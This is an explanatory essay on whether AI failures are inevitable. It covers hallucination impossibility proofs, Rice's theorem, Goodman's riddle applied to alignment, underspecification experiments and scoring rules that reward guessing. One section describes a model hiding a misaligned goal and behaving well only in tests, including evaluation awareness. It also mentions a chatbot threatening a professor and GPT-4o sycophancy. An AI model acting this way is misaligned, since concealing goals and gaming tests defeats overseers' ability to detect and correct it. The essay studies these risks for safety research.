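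| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, in published research and OpenAI's own discussions | Yes, but the release process had no sycophancy test | Yes: OpenAI evaluated the combined update | Doubtful: tests for similar faults did not block launches |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes: Tay in 2016 | Cheap: sample replies to real posts | Only if xAI had tested the whole live system, not just the model | Unknown |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Only as a general problem with rewards | Cheap for a known word, laborious for an unknown one | Yes for GPT-5.5: employees noticed in testing | No, and the harm was slight |
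| Cybersecurity tests, summer 2026 | Yes, in milder forms | Cheap for leaks in the test environment, harder for a disposition | No: the conditions differed from ordinary use | Unknown |

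## Proofs that every language model must err somewhere

Several researchers have tried to prove that some AI failures would survive every possible improvement. Chatbot incidents cannot establish this, although they can show that developers missed failures they could have found. The most widely cited attempt is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Its first theorem concerns any computably enumerable set of language models, meaning a set whose members a computer program could list one after another. For every such set there is a "ground truth", a rule giving the correct answer to each question, on which every model in the set gets at least one answer wrong. The ground truth is computable, so some program could work out all the correct answers. The set may be infinite, and one such set contains every language model in use today.

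### The diagonal argument

The proof adapts a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models each answer three questions with whole numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Truth that defeats each model once | 5 | 3 | 4 |
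| Truth that defeats each model repeatedly | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Adding one to each number on the diagonal, shown in bold, gives the first truth row. Model 1 answered 4 to question 1, so the correct answer is 5. Model 2 answered 2 to question 2, so the correct answer is 3. Model 3 gets question 3 wrong in the same way, even though it happens to get question 1 right. This method gives every model a question it gets wrong, even if the lists of models and questions never end.

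More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every stage of its training, starting with the untrained model and adding a row after each example. Having a model check its own work doesn't help either, because the model and its checking routine together are just another program.

A second theorem extends the result from one mistake per model to infinitely many. In the last row of the table, the correct answer to each question is one more than the largest answer given by the models up to that point in the list. For question 2, the larger of the answers from models 1 and 2 is 7, so the correct answer is 8. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and model 3 on every question from the third onwards.

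This version needs an unlimited number of possible answers. If the only answers are yes and no, and two models disagree on a question, one of them must be right. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, try to cover that case by choosing the correct answer to each question so that it contradicts one particular model, but the formula in their proof picks each model only once. Picking the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on fixes this, because every model then comes up infinitely often.

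In the first version, a program can find the correct answer to question 50 by running model 50 on that question and adding one. The same method works for every question, so there is a program that answers them all correctly. That program isn't on the list, because if it were, its answer to the question with its own number would have to be one more than itself. The theorem therefore shows that any list of programs leaves out some program that would have done better, but not that there are questions no program could answer.

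### What the theorem assumes

In this theorem, a "model" is any program that always finishes and returns text, regardless of its architecture or training method. This includes programs written entirely by hand and the neuro-symbolic hybrids that Marcus favours. The theorem therefore does not support the part of the intrinsic view that attributes failures to learning from data.

The assumptions about truth are more restrictive. Each question is assumed to have exactly one correct answer, which excludes requests such as "summarise this letter". A bigger problem is that the correct answers depend on what the models reply, as if an examiner wrote the answer key after reading the candidates' papers. Real facts, such as Lima being the capital of Peru, don't depend on any model's reply.

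Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. But the theorem shows only that each model would fail under some possible truth, which may not be the actual one. By contrast, an appendix to the same paper shows that if a program can list all the truths a model might face, some model can learn any of them from a finite number of examples and make no mistakes afterwards. It can adopt the first truth on the list that fits all the examples so far, and move to the next one that fits when a new example contradicts it.

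The paper also gives examples whose correct answers do not depend on the models. One task is to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles each time the length increases by one, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must eventually fail. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the researchers tested five models from the Llama and GPT families on this task, and all five failed by length seven.

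Yet a complete answer at length seven is only 128 strings, or 896 letters, and would have fitted easily into any of the models' replies. A theorem about what happens as strings grow without limit cannot explain a failure at such a short length. The instructions also told the models not to reply with a script, although a few lines of code would have produced the answer. All five models also failed to pick out the fifth character of a 256-character string, a task that the paper classes as learnable. These were ordinary defects of the models of the time, and developers could hope to fix them.

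The last assumption is that "I don't know" counts as a mistake, because the formal definition treats any reply other than the single correct one as a hallucination. Of the two main replies to the theorem, one accepts this strict definition and addresses how often mistakes would occur, and the other rejects the definition.

### How infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) first strengthen the theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They allow a question to have several acceptable answers and show that there is a single ground truth for which every computable model errs on infinitely many questions. No program can compute this ground truth, since such a program would be a model that never erred. They then prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made as small as anyone likes.

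The two results are compatible because the number of prompts a model fails on does not determine how often it fails. Suppose the possible prompts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that users send the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that fails on every prompt after the twentieth fails on infinitely many prompts, but the probability that a user sends one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A model that fails only on the first prompt gives a wrong answer half the time.

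The positive theorem assumes that the training questions are drawn independently from the same population as the questions users will ask, that the training answers are acceptable, and that there are enough examples. To work out in advance how many examples are enough, the developer needs to know an upper limit on how often long questions occur. The theorem assumes nothing about grammar, meaning or the nature of truth.

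Its proof relies on a crude program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when asked that question again, and returns a blank for any other question. As the training set grows, the program is less likely to be asked a question that isn't in it. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. If the alphabet has 27 characters and just under one question in 200 is longer than 20 characters, the formula in the proof requires about 10³⁴ examples for 99 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Real training sets contain trillions of tokens, or somewhat more than 10¹².

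Suzuki and colleagues do not propose using this program. They also prove that no method can avoid the exponential growth unless it exploits some regularity in language. Real models do exploit such regularities, but the theorem does not establish how much this reduces the data they need. It does show that the diagonal argument cannot be the reason a chatbot hallucinates often. The cause must be the data or the algorithm, including limits on computing time, and people can work on both.

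Suzuki and colleagues concede that whether a tiny probability of error is acceptable may depend on the field. They point to information theory, where engineers compress messages by a method that loses a few very unusual ones. The probabilities describe normal use. If an attacker searches for prompts that cause failures, prompts that almost nobody would otherwise have sent become common.

### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

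OpenAI's researchers counter the claim that errors are inevitable by describing a machine that anyone could build. It has a database of questions and answers, including one about the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood as long as the database is correct.

Xu and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions. But they argue that once it answers a question from outside its training data, the diagonal construction applies to that answer, so the model hallucinates in some formal world. For the calculator, that would have to be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11, so the argument does not show that the calculator makes errors in the actual world.

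Whether the machine is still a language model depends on the definition. It is a program that always finishes and returns text, so it meets the definition in the theorem. It is not a language model in the statistical sense, which requires its probabilities to match those of real text. OpenAI's paper itself notes that a program which always abstains, or which only repeats its training text, fails at that task, and the database machine fails too. For that reason the paper limits inevitability to base models, which have had pretraining but not the further training that can move a model away from imitating text. (The statistical lower bound behind that claim is a different argument from the diagonal one.)

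For users, the definition matters less than how many questions the machine can answer. People value chatbots because they respond sensibly to questions that nobody has stored, and the database machine declines nearly all of those. The machine is a counterexample to the claim that any program which answers questions must sometimes hallucinate, but it does not show that a general-purpose assistant could avoid hallucination and remain useful. A developer building a system between these two has to trade off how many questions it answers against how many it gets wrong.

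In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) proves a limit on that trade for certain questions in mathematics. A formal theory of arithmetic, which consists of axioms and rules of proof, proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can answer yes to everything the theory proves and no to everything it refutes, even if it is free to abstain on the rest. If one could, the statements it answered yes to would form a set containing every provable statement and no refutable one, and a program could always decide whether a statement belonged to that set. Logicians have long known that no such set exists. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on infinitely many statements that the theory settles, since a lookup table could supply the missing answers if there were only finitely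 many.

The limit depends on the requirement that the program finish. A program that may run forever can search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and reply when it finds either. The limit also does not apply to some branches of mathematics. For example, a program can settle every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Imamura adds that the theorem provides no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

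### Rice's theorem and the length of a prompt

A different argument for the intrinsic view concerns checking models. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, such as "never outputs a false drug dose". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

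The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will print a false drug dose. To find out whether some program P stops, someone could write a second program that runs P without showing its output and then, if P stops, prints a false dose. The second program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

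Although a language model is a program, Rice's theorem leaves open the possibility that a test could certify one as safe, for two reasons. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but people have proved that particular programs behave correctly. The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and its developer can cap the length of the reply, so every run ends. It also accepts prompts only up to a fixed length, so there are finitely many of them. With the randomness switched off, a tester could in principle try every prompt and compare each reply with the correct one.

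A limit on prompt length makes it possible in principle to test every prompt, but there are still far too many to test in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Testing them at a billion prompts a second would take about 3 × 10³³ years, and somebody would still have to supply the correct answers. A mathematical proof can cover many cases without trying each one, but it needs an exact definition of failure. Nobody has an exact definition of "states a falsehood", which is why Xu and colleagues used an artificial formal world.

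The same limit contradicts the claim of infinitely many errors, because a model with finitely many possible prompts cannot fail on infinitely many. An enormous lookup table could answer every possible prompt correctly, though nobody could compile it. AI agents are a partial exception, because an agent that can save notes to files and keep working indefinitely is closer to the unbounded programs that Rice's theorem covers.

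### Restating the limits and designing around them

Later papers repeat these arguments with varying care. Mohsin and colleagues add a theorem about the halting problem. Any model that must answer "stops" or "runs forever" to every question about a program will be wrong infinitely often, because a finite number of mistakes could be corrected with a table, and the model and table together would then solve the halting problem. This improves on the diagonal argument in one respect, because the correct answers are mathematical facts that do not depend on the models. The paper stresses that users do ask chatbots whether a loop will terminate. But many of these loops are easy to settle, and the theorem does not cover a model that may reply that it cannot tell.

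*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, goes much further. It concludes that hallucinations are unavoidable, citing the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any sufficiently rich and consistent system of axioms leaves some statements undecided. Suzuki and colleagues make the good point that a model can simply say when a statement is undecided. For example, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and a model can say so. Most everyday hallucinations also have nothing to do with undecidable statements. When a chatbot invented a dissertation title three times for OpenAI's researchers, the real title was a matter of public record.

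Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, describe a more practical limit. A model has finite capacity, so it cannot store an unlimited amount of incompressible information. Their example is a request to recite the third paragraph on page 78 of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* word for word. A model that lacks the passage may paraphrase it or make something up, but it could also decline or look the passage up.

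Shi and colleagues also prove that a model that consults an outside source can avoid hallucination entirely, but this follows from their definition of truth as whatever the source returns. Real sources contain errors, and a model can misread a correct one. Xu and colleagues likewise exempt models with search engines or databases from their theorem, because these tools supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. That exemption holds only if the tool has the right information. Moreover, a program can include a fixed database as data, so a model connected to one is still a program that finishes and returns text, and the diagonal argument applies to the combination.

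Other authors draw advice for engineers from these limits. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theorem to argue for reducing and managing hallucination rather than trying to eliminate it. Shi and colleagues propose that developers match a task's difficulty to the computing power of the system performing it. This is sensible but hard to apply without knowing a given system's limit.

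Guo (2026) tries to supply such numbers in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*. Guo writes that "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule", and gives each of the thesis's sixteen limits a boundary that can be calculated, a penalty for crossing it and a recommendation. The main limit is a depth of reasoning beyond which a transformer's accuracy collapses. Guo calculates this depth from the number and width of the model's layers, and measured it at between 19 and 31 across twelve architectures. Extra training on worked solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy, while systems that could use tools did better. This limit comes from the design of transformers rather than from a diagonal argument, and it is more useful to an engineer, who can respond by handing long calculations to another program.

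### From existence to rates

The proofs concern only one meaning of "unfixable", that the number of failures will never reach zero. They establish this for a program that must answer every question about whether other programs stop, but not for a chatbot that answers everyday questions and may decline some of them. They do not rule out predicting which replies will be wrong, or reducing the number of failures with better benchmarks.

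These proofs don't show how often a model will err. They hold equally for a model that errs on every second question and one that errs once in a trillion. Xu and colleagues list the risk of hallucination on real problems as an open question and suggest that probabilistic methods could help to bound it. Any such bound requires a description of the questions people actually ask, which the diagonal argument doesn't use. With that description, researchers can measure a failure rate by sampling or derive one from assumptions about the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for facts that appear only once in the training data.

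## Whether finite testing can say anything about untested situations

Marcus Arvan, the philosopher who holds the strong form of the intrinsic view, argues that no amount of testing can show how a model will behave in untested situations. He made the case in a paper in AI & Society and, more briefly, in Scientific American in January 2025. His argument is about what people can know, unlike the diagonal argument, which was about whether models err. He holds that even if a model never failed, its developers could not know that it never would.

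### Arvan's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Users can put a model in an unlimited number of situations.
2. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of those situations.
3. Infinitely many functions agree with any given set of test results but differ from one another elsewhere. (A function here is a complete rule for what the model does in every situation.)
4. Test results therefore cannot show which of these functions the model has learned.
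5. Nobody can therefore reliably establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with human values, until it misbehaves.

Arvan's example compares two functions: telling humans the truth, and telling humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lying. Every honest answer before that date fits both. The date has passed without any model taking power, which rules out the second function, but the example works with any later date.

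Arvan applies the same reasoning to interpretability research, which examines a network's internals to work out what it has learned. Anthropic has reported isolating millions of concepts in one of its models, and Arvan replies that this evidence also comes from a tiny share of the possible situations. The journal paper goes further, concluding that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned because misaligned functions always vastly outnumber aligned ones. As a remedy, Arvan proposes treating models as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

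### Green and grue

The argument adapts a puzzle from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, known as the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces it by comparing two inferences. One piece of copper conducting electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room being a third son is not evidence that all the men there are. Both inferences go from one case to a general statement of the same grammatical form, so the form cannot explain why only the first is good.

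Goodman sharpened the problem by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. These observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after t will be blue. Arvan's example has the same structure, with honest answers in place of green emeralds and lies in place of blue ones.

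Grammar and logic do not favour "green" over "grue", even though the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Goodman argued this by introducing a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a time. Goodman concluded that people rely on "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more predictions. This describes how people choose their predictions but does not guarantee that the predictions will come true.

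Philosophers still disagree about the riddle. Scorzato proposes to solve it by combining an account of measurement with one of complexity, and considers it more important than ever now that AI systems learn from data.

The symmetry between the two languages matters less for a language model than for an emerald, because a model is a particular program. To be honest only until a certain date, it must have some way to get the date, compare it with the deadline and change its answers. A plainly honest model needs none of these steps, and renaming the behaviours does not remove them from the other model. Goodman's more general point still applies, because data alone never select one function from all those that fit. In machine learning, the selection also depends on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the data equally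 well.

### Whether the argument needs infinity

The number of possible prompts is finite because prompt length is limited, although Arvan writes that it is uncountably large. The outside world may vary without limit, but it affects the model only through the tokens in the prompt, so the model can't distinguish between situations that produce the same tokens. The number of functions a network can learn is finite too. Arvan puts ChatGPT at around 1.75 trillion parameters. If the software stores each one in 16 bits, the parameters have at most 2 to the power of 28 trillion possible settings.

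Correcting this barely weakens the argument. Suppose there are only 20 possible questions, and that a model either answers each one truthfully or lies. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of behaviour. If the model answers the first ten questions truthfully, 1,024 patterns still fit, and only one is truthful throughout. With a realistic number of prompts, the honest pattern would be one of far more. Arvan's own comparison is with chess, which has an enormous but finite number of possible games.

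### Counting functions and weighing them

The weak step is inferring how likely each function is from how many functions fit the results. If the 1,024 remaining patterns were all equally likely, ten honest answers would give the tester no information about the eleventh, which is truthful in exactly half of those patterns. The same would be true after nineteen honest answers. It would also be true of any other skill, so a model trained on a million sums would still be guessing on the next one. In practice, models correctly answer many questions that don't appear in their training data, so training does not make every function equally likely.

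Probability theory shows what test results can and cannot do here. The odds of the honest function against the date function, after some tests, are

odds before the tests × (probability of the results if the model is honest) ÷ (probability of the results if it follows the date function).

Both functions predict honest answers in every test, so the two probabilities are equal and the odds between the functions don't change. Arvan is right that such tests cannot distinguish the two. But if the date function started out a million times less likely than the honest one, it remains a million times less likely after any number of honest answers.

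Having infinitely many rivals doesn't change this, because their combined probability may still be small, just as a model can fail on infinitely many prompts that users almost never send. To support the claim that misalignment is always far more probable, Arvan would have to give a reason to think the rivals' combined probability is large, and their number alone doesn't show that.

The starting odds come from the learning method. For example, a model might have two adjustable parameters, a and b, and predict a times its first input plus b times its second. If its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct answer of 2, any a and b that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 1,000 and −998. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Here both parameters have the same effect,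 so if they start at zero, they rise together and stop at 1 and 1. The algorithm reaches this solution every time it starts from zero, even though infinitely many others fit the example equally well.

That preference may be wrong for the task. If the correct answer depends only on the first input, the right parameters are 2 and 0, and the trained model will give wrong answers when the second input changes. The result also depends on the starting parameters. If training starts from 4 and 0, both parameters fall by 1 and stop at 3 and −1, which fit the training example equally well.

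The preference for simple functions that people often attribute to learning methods counts against most grue-like rules, but less than it may seem. Specifying one minute in the next ten years takes about 22 bits, since there are about five million minutes to choose from. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, a rule to start lying at that minute becomes about five million times less likely. But there are also about five million such rules, so their combined probability is reduced only by the bits needed to describe the switch itself. A rule such as "tell the truth while somebody can stop you" doesn't need any bits to specify a date.

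Statistical learning theory studies mathematically when a rule fitted to a sample will work on new cases. *Statistical learning theory* (2011), a summary of work by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, argues that successful prediction depends on balancing fit to the data against the "VC dimension" of the rules under consideration, not on how briefly the rules can be described. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases, suitably chosen, that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer yes below some cutoff and no above it can give a single number either label. Given two numbers, they can never answer no to the smaller and yes to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. If a set of rules could match any record, its VC dimension would be unlimited, and a perfect fit to past cases would be no guide to new ones.

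Arvan's date functions are cutoff rules of this kind, under which a model is honest before some date and dishonest after it. If testers could sample dates from the whole period in which people will use the model, a few dozen tests would locate the cutoff fairly closely. The theory's guarantees fail here because they cover only new cases from the same population as the sample, and all the tests take place before the release. Arvan's problem is therefore an extreme case of distribution shift.

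Testers can largely get around this problem for dates. A language model has no clock and gets the date from its prompt or other text that the surrounding software supplies. A tester in 2024 could have told the model that it was 1 January 2026 and watched what it did. The other half of Arvan's example, power over humanity, is much harder to fake convincingly.

It is less clear how far these results explain large networks. A large network can fit even random labels if it is trained long enough, so a low VC dimension cannot be the reason it does well on new questions. Researchers have good evidence that training is much more likely to produce some functions than others, but they cannot yet predict which one a given training run will produce.

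### Fifty copies of one image classifier

Engineers had met a practical form of this problem before anyone applied it to chatbots. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are set aside for testing. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on other data.

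Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Different pairs of β and D can therefore fit the early case counts equally well. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with four infectious days gives an early growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.35 a day with ten infectious days. But the model predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 36 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, its forecast depended largely on the value of D at which they started the fitting.

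To look for the same effect in neural networks, they then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the parameters' initial values. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on distorted versions of them.

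| Test photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation between copies | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
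| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones were more than 20 times as spread out. Scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do best on pixelated ones. BiT handled the distortions far better on average, but its copies' scores on them still varied.

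The fall in average accuracy and the spread between copies are different problems. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the first with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, so any copy that fitted those pictures well would tend to rely on the marks, and testing one copy would reveal the problem. When copies differ, a test result holds only for the copy tested, so a developer who retrains the model has to test it again, even if only the seed has changed.

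The team found the same thing in BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They pretrained it five times, then trained each version 20 times on a task that involves working out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The team then gave them sentences in which the wording alone settled the answer, and measured how much the models relied on gender stereotypes about occupations instead. The correlation between a model's gender bias for each occupation and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. This correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a company that picked the most accurate model would have been picking its level of stereotyping more or less at random.

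These experiments support Arvan's premise that many functions fit the same test results, using ordinary functions from real training. They do not support the conclusion that tests cannot tell such functions apart, since D'Amour and colleagues did so by writing more tests. The team recommends that developers explicitly test every behaviour they need that ordinary held-out data do not guarantee, which is close to the weak form of the benchmark view. But this approach requires many tests. When the team put 100 versions of BERT through stress tests on whether one sentence follows from another, success on one kind of test was usually a poor predictor of success on a different kind, so developers can't take a few stress tests as a proxy for the rest.

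The models in these experiments are very old. Arvan estimates that ChatGPT has roughly 5,000 times as many parameters as that version of BERT. Training 50 full copies of a leading model just to compare them would be prohibitively expensive, and some later researchers look inside a single model instead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model can stop relying on memorised facts and develop a compact "circuit", an internal mechanism that connects them. This change is clear in small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first they get only the training sums right, but after much more training they fairly suddenly get the others right too.

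That is encouraging, because a network that has learned the general method will also get untested sums right. But the same work reports that language models run quite different mechanisms in parallel, so a model may contain both a sound method and a set of shortcuts. The ambiguity that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies could then also exist within one model, with a sound method producing the answers in the tests and a shortcut producing the answer to some unfamiliar prompt.

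### Gravity, chips and police

If infinitely many alternatives made knowledge impossible, they would do so in many areas besides AI. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, makes the comparison with gravity. Everything observed so far fits one theory in which gravity works forever and infinitely many in which it stops at some later date, such as next year or the year after. Similarly, the record of a bridge that has stood for a century fits the theory that it will fall next week, and a colleague who has been honest for 20 years may have been following a rule to be honest only until a certain date.

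The question's author anticipates this and replies that people can safely prefer simple explanations of nature but not of language models, because learning algorithms can have complex, unintended consequences. This is a fair reason for extra caution about models. But it is a different argument from the original, because it depends on how training works, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

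One of the replies cites Intel, which spent $475 million on a recall in 1994 because its Pentium processor made mistakes in division. Testing a divider on every pair of 64-bit numbers would take about 10²² years at a billion pairs a second, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs. Intel turned to formal verification, mathematically proving that a design meets its specification, and according to the reply it has since avoided another major recall over a design mistake. Engineers can therefore know something about how a device will behave on untested inputs if they can reason about how it works. The comparison with language models is imperfect, however, because honesty and alignment have no definition as exact as that of division. The reply acknowledges that a method for aligning AI would be much harder to develop.

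Arvan's preferred remedy, deterrence, is open to the same objection. People's confidence in it rests on a finite record of cases where the threat of punishment worked. That record fits the rule "obey the law while the police are watching", but it also fits infinitely many rules under which people stop obeying next month. If past experience is good enough evidence for deterrence, it can also be good enough for testing.

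Arvan could answer that people are a special case, because they resemble one another and history contains many examples of what they do when they gain power, whereas no such record exists for language models. That difference is real, but it makes deterrence look worse as a remedy for AI. A threat works only on something that wants to avoid the penalty and expects to be caught, and it is much less clear whether a model meets those conditions than whether a person does. In Arvan's example, the model starts lying when it gains power over humanity, and by then no police force could punish it.

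### A model that behaves well only in tests

The argument is much stronger without the counting. Suppose training has given a capable model a goal its developers did not intend. If the model can work out that bad behaviour in tests would lead them to retrain it, behaving well until misbehaviour can succeed is a sensible way to pursue that goal. Arvan makes this point in Scientific American, writing that the best strategy for achieving misaligned goals is to hide them. Unlike "grue", this policy needs no arbitrary date. It follows from the goal together with ordinary planning, so a general preference for simple functions does not make its probability negligible.

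*Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on how developers might control the motivations of advanced AI systems, calls a context a "dangerous input" if the system could really succeed in going rogue there. Developers most need good behaviour on these inputs, but they cannot safely create them for a test. Arvan notes that researchers can have a model simulate control of critical infrastructure, but must then hope that it would behave the same way with real infrastructure.

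Since a model responds only to tokens, a perfect imitation of a dangerous input would produce the same behaviour as the original. Real imitations are imperfect, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. How much testing can reveal depends on how often the imitation works. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it mistakes a test for real use, and each test has an independent 2 per cent chance of fooling it. Then 200 tests have a 98 per cent chance of exposing the misbehaviour at least once. If each test has only a one in a million chance of fooling the model, 200 tests have about a one in 5,000 chance of exposing it.

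This version of the argument shows that if a model has a hidden goal and is good at recognising tests, passing them is weak evidence of safety. It does not show that models have such goals. The incidents with which Arvan opens the article are poor evidence of concealment, since a chatbot that threatens a philosophy professor with death within months of its release is misbehaving openly. Those incidents look more like the ordinary distribution shift that D'Amour and colleagues studied, and better tests can expose such failures.

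Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. A model that behaves differently once it has real power must contain a mechanism that detects the opportunity and changes its behaviour, and that mechanism is present in the network during testing even if no test triggers it. Arvan's claim that no research could reveal such a rule in advance is therefore too strong. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for making interpretability a central aim of AI development, because a model's replies alone may not show whether they rest on sound reasoning, accidental correlations or misaligned goals. It also concedes that the methods are hard to scale and that a network's internal concepts may not match human ones.

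Some specialists doubt that such methods will ever be dependable enough. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* rejects its author's earlier view that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. Interpretability can also give stronger evidence that a model is deceptive than that it is honest. If researchers find machinery that makes a model lie once it has power, they have good reason not to release it, but if they find nothing, they may not have known what to look for.

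## False answers and the scoring rules that reward guessing

A model may state a falsehood because its training data never contained the answer, or because its developers' tests gave no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue for both causes in a paper posted as a preprint in September 2025 and published in revised form in Nature in April 2026. They derive a minimum error rate for models that have just finished pretraining, which supports the view that AI failures are inherent. They also attribute the persistence of hallucination to how developers score their models, which supports the view that better benchmarks can prevent such failures.

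### Judging statements and producing them

The derivation starts with a task that looks easier than writing, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability, and the tester can count a statement as "judged valid" if that probability is above some threshold. A model that wrote only truths would have to concentrate its probability on truths, which would also make it a good judge. So if judging validity is hard, writing only truths must be hard too.

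Kalai and colleagues make this exact:

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model produces is false, and m is the share of statements that the model misclassifies. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and the threshold is 1/|E|. Finally, δ, which measures calibration, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

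The factor of two comes from comparing the two tasks. A falsehood that the model produces with probability above 1/|E| makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so this kind of misjudgement adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its error rate on the test. The model can also misjudge a truth by giving it a probability below that threshold. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Truths below the threshold get at most 1/|E| each, so they account for little of that total, and most of it goes to falsehoods.

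An example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only thing to write about is one person's birthday, and the model has never seen it. The best it can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so all the dates are classified as invalid. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. Nothing lies above the threshold in the model's output or in the text, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's real error rate is 364/365, both of which are 99.73 per cent to two decimal places.

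Spelling is different because it follows patterns, and a model that has learned them can judge the spelling of words that were not in its training data. OpenAI compares predicting birthdays to predicting a pet's date of birth from its photograph, which no algorithm can learn to do.

### When a fifth of birthdays appear once

Getting from one birthday to an overall error rate requires an estimate of how often a model will face a fact that its training data lacked. Alan Turing devised a method for problems of this type. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 do not contain that person's birthday. A new mention is in much the same position as the one removed, so it too has about a 20 per cent chance of concerning somebody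 whose birthday was not in the training data.

Kalai and colleagues call this 20 per cent the singleton rate, sr, and prove that with at least 99 per cent probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

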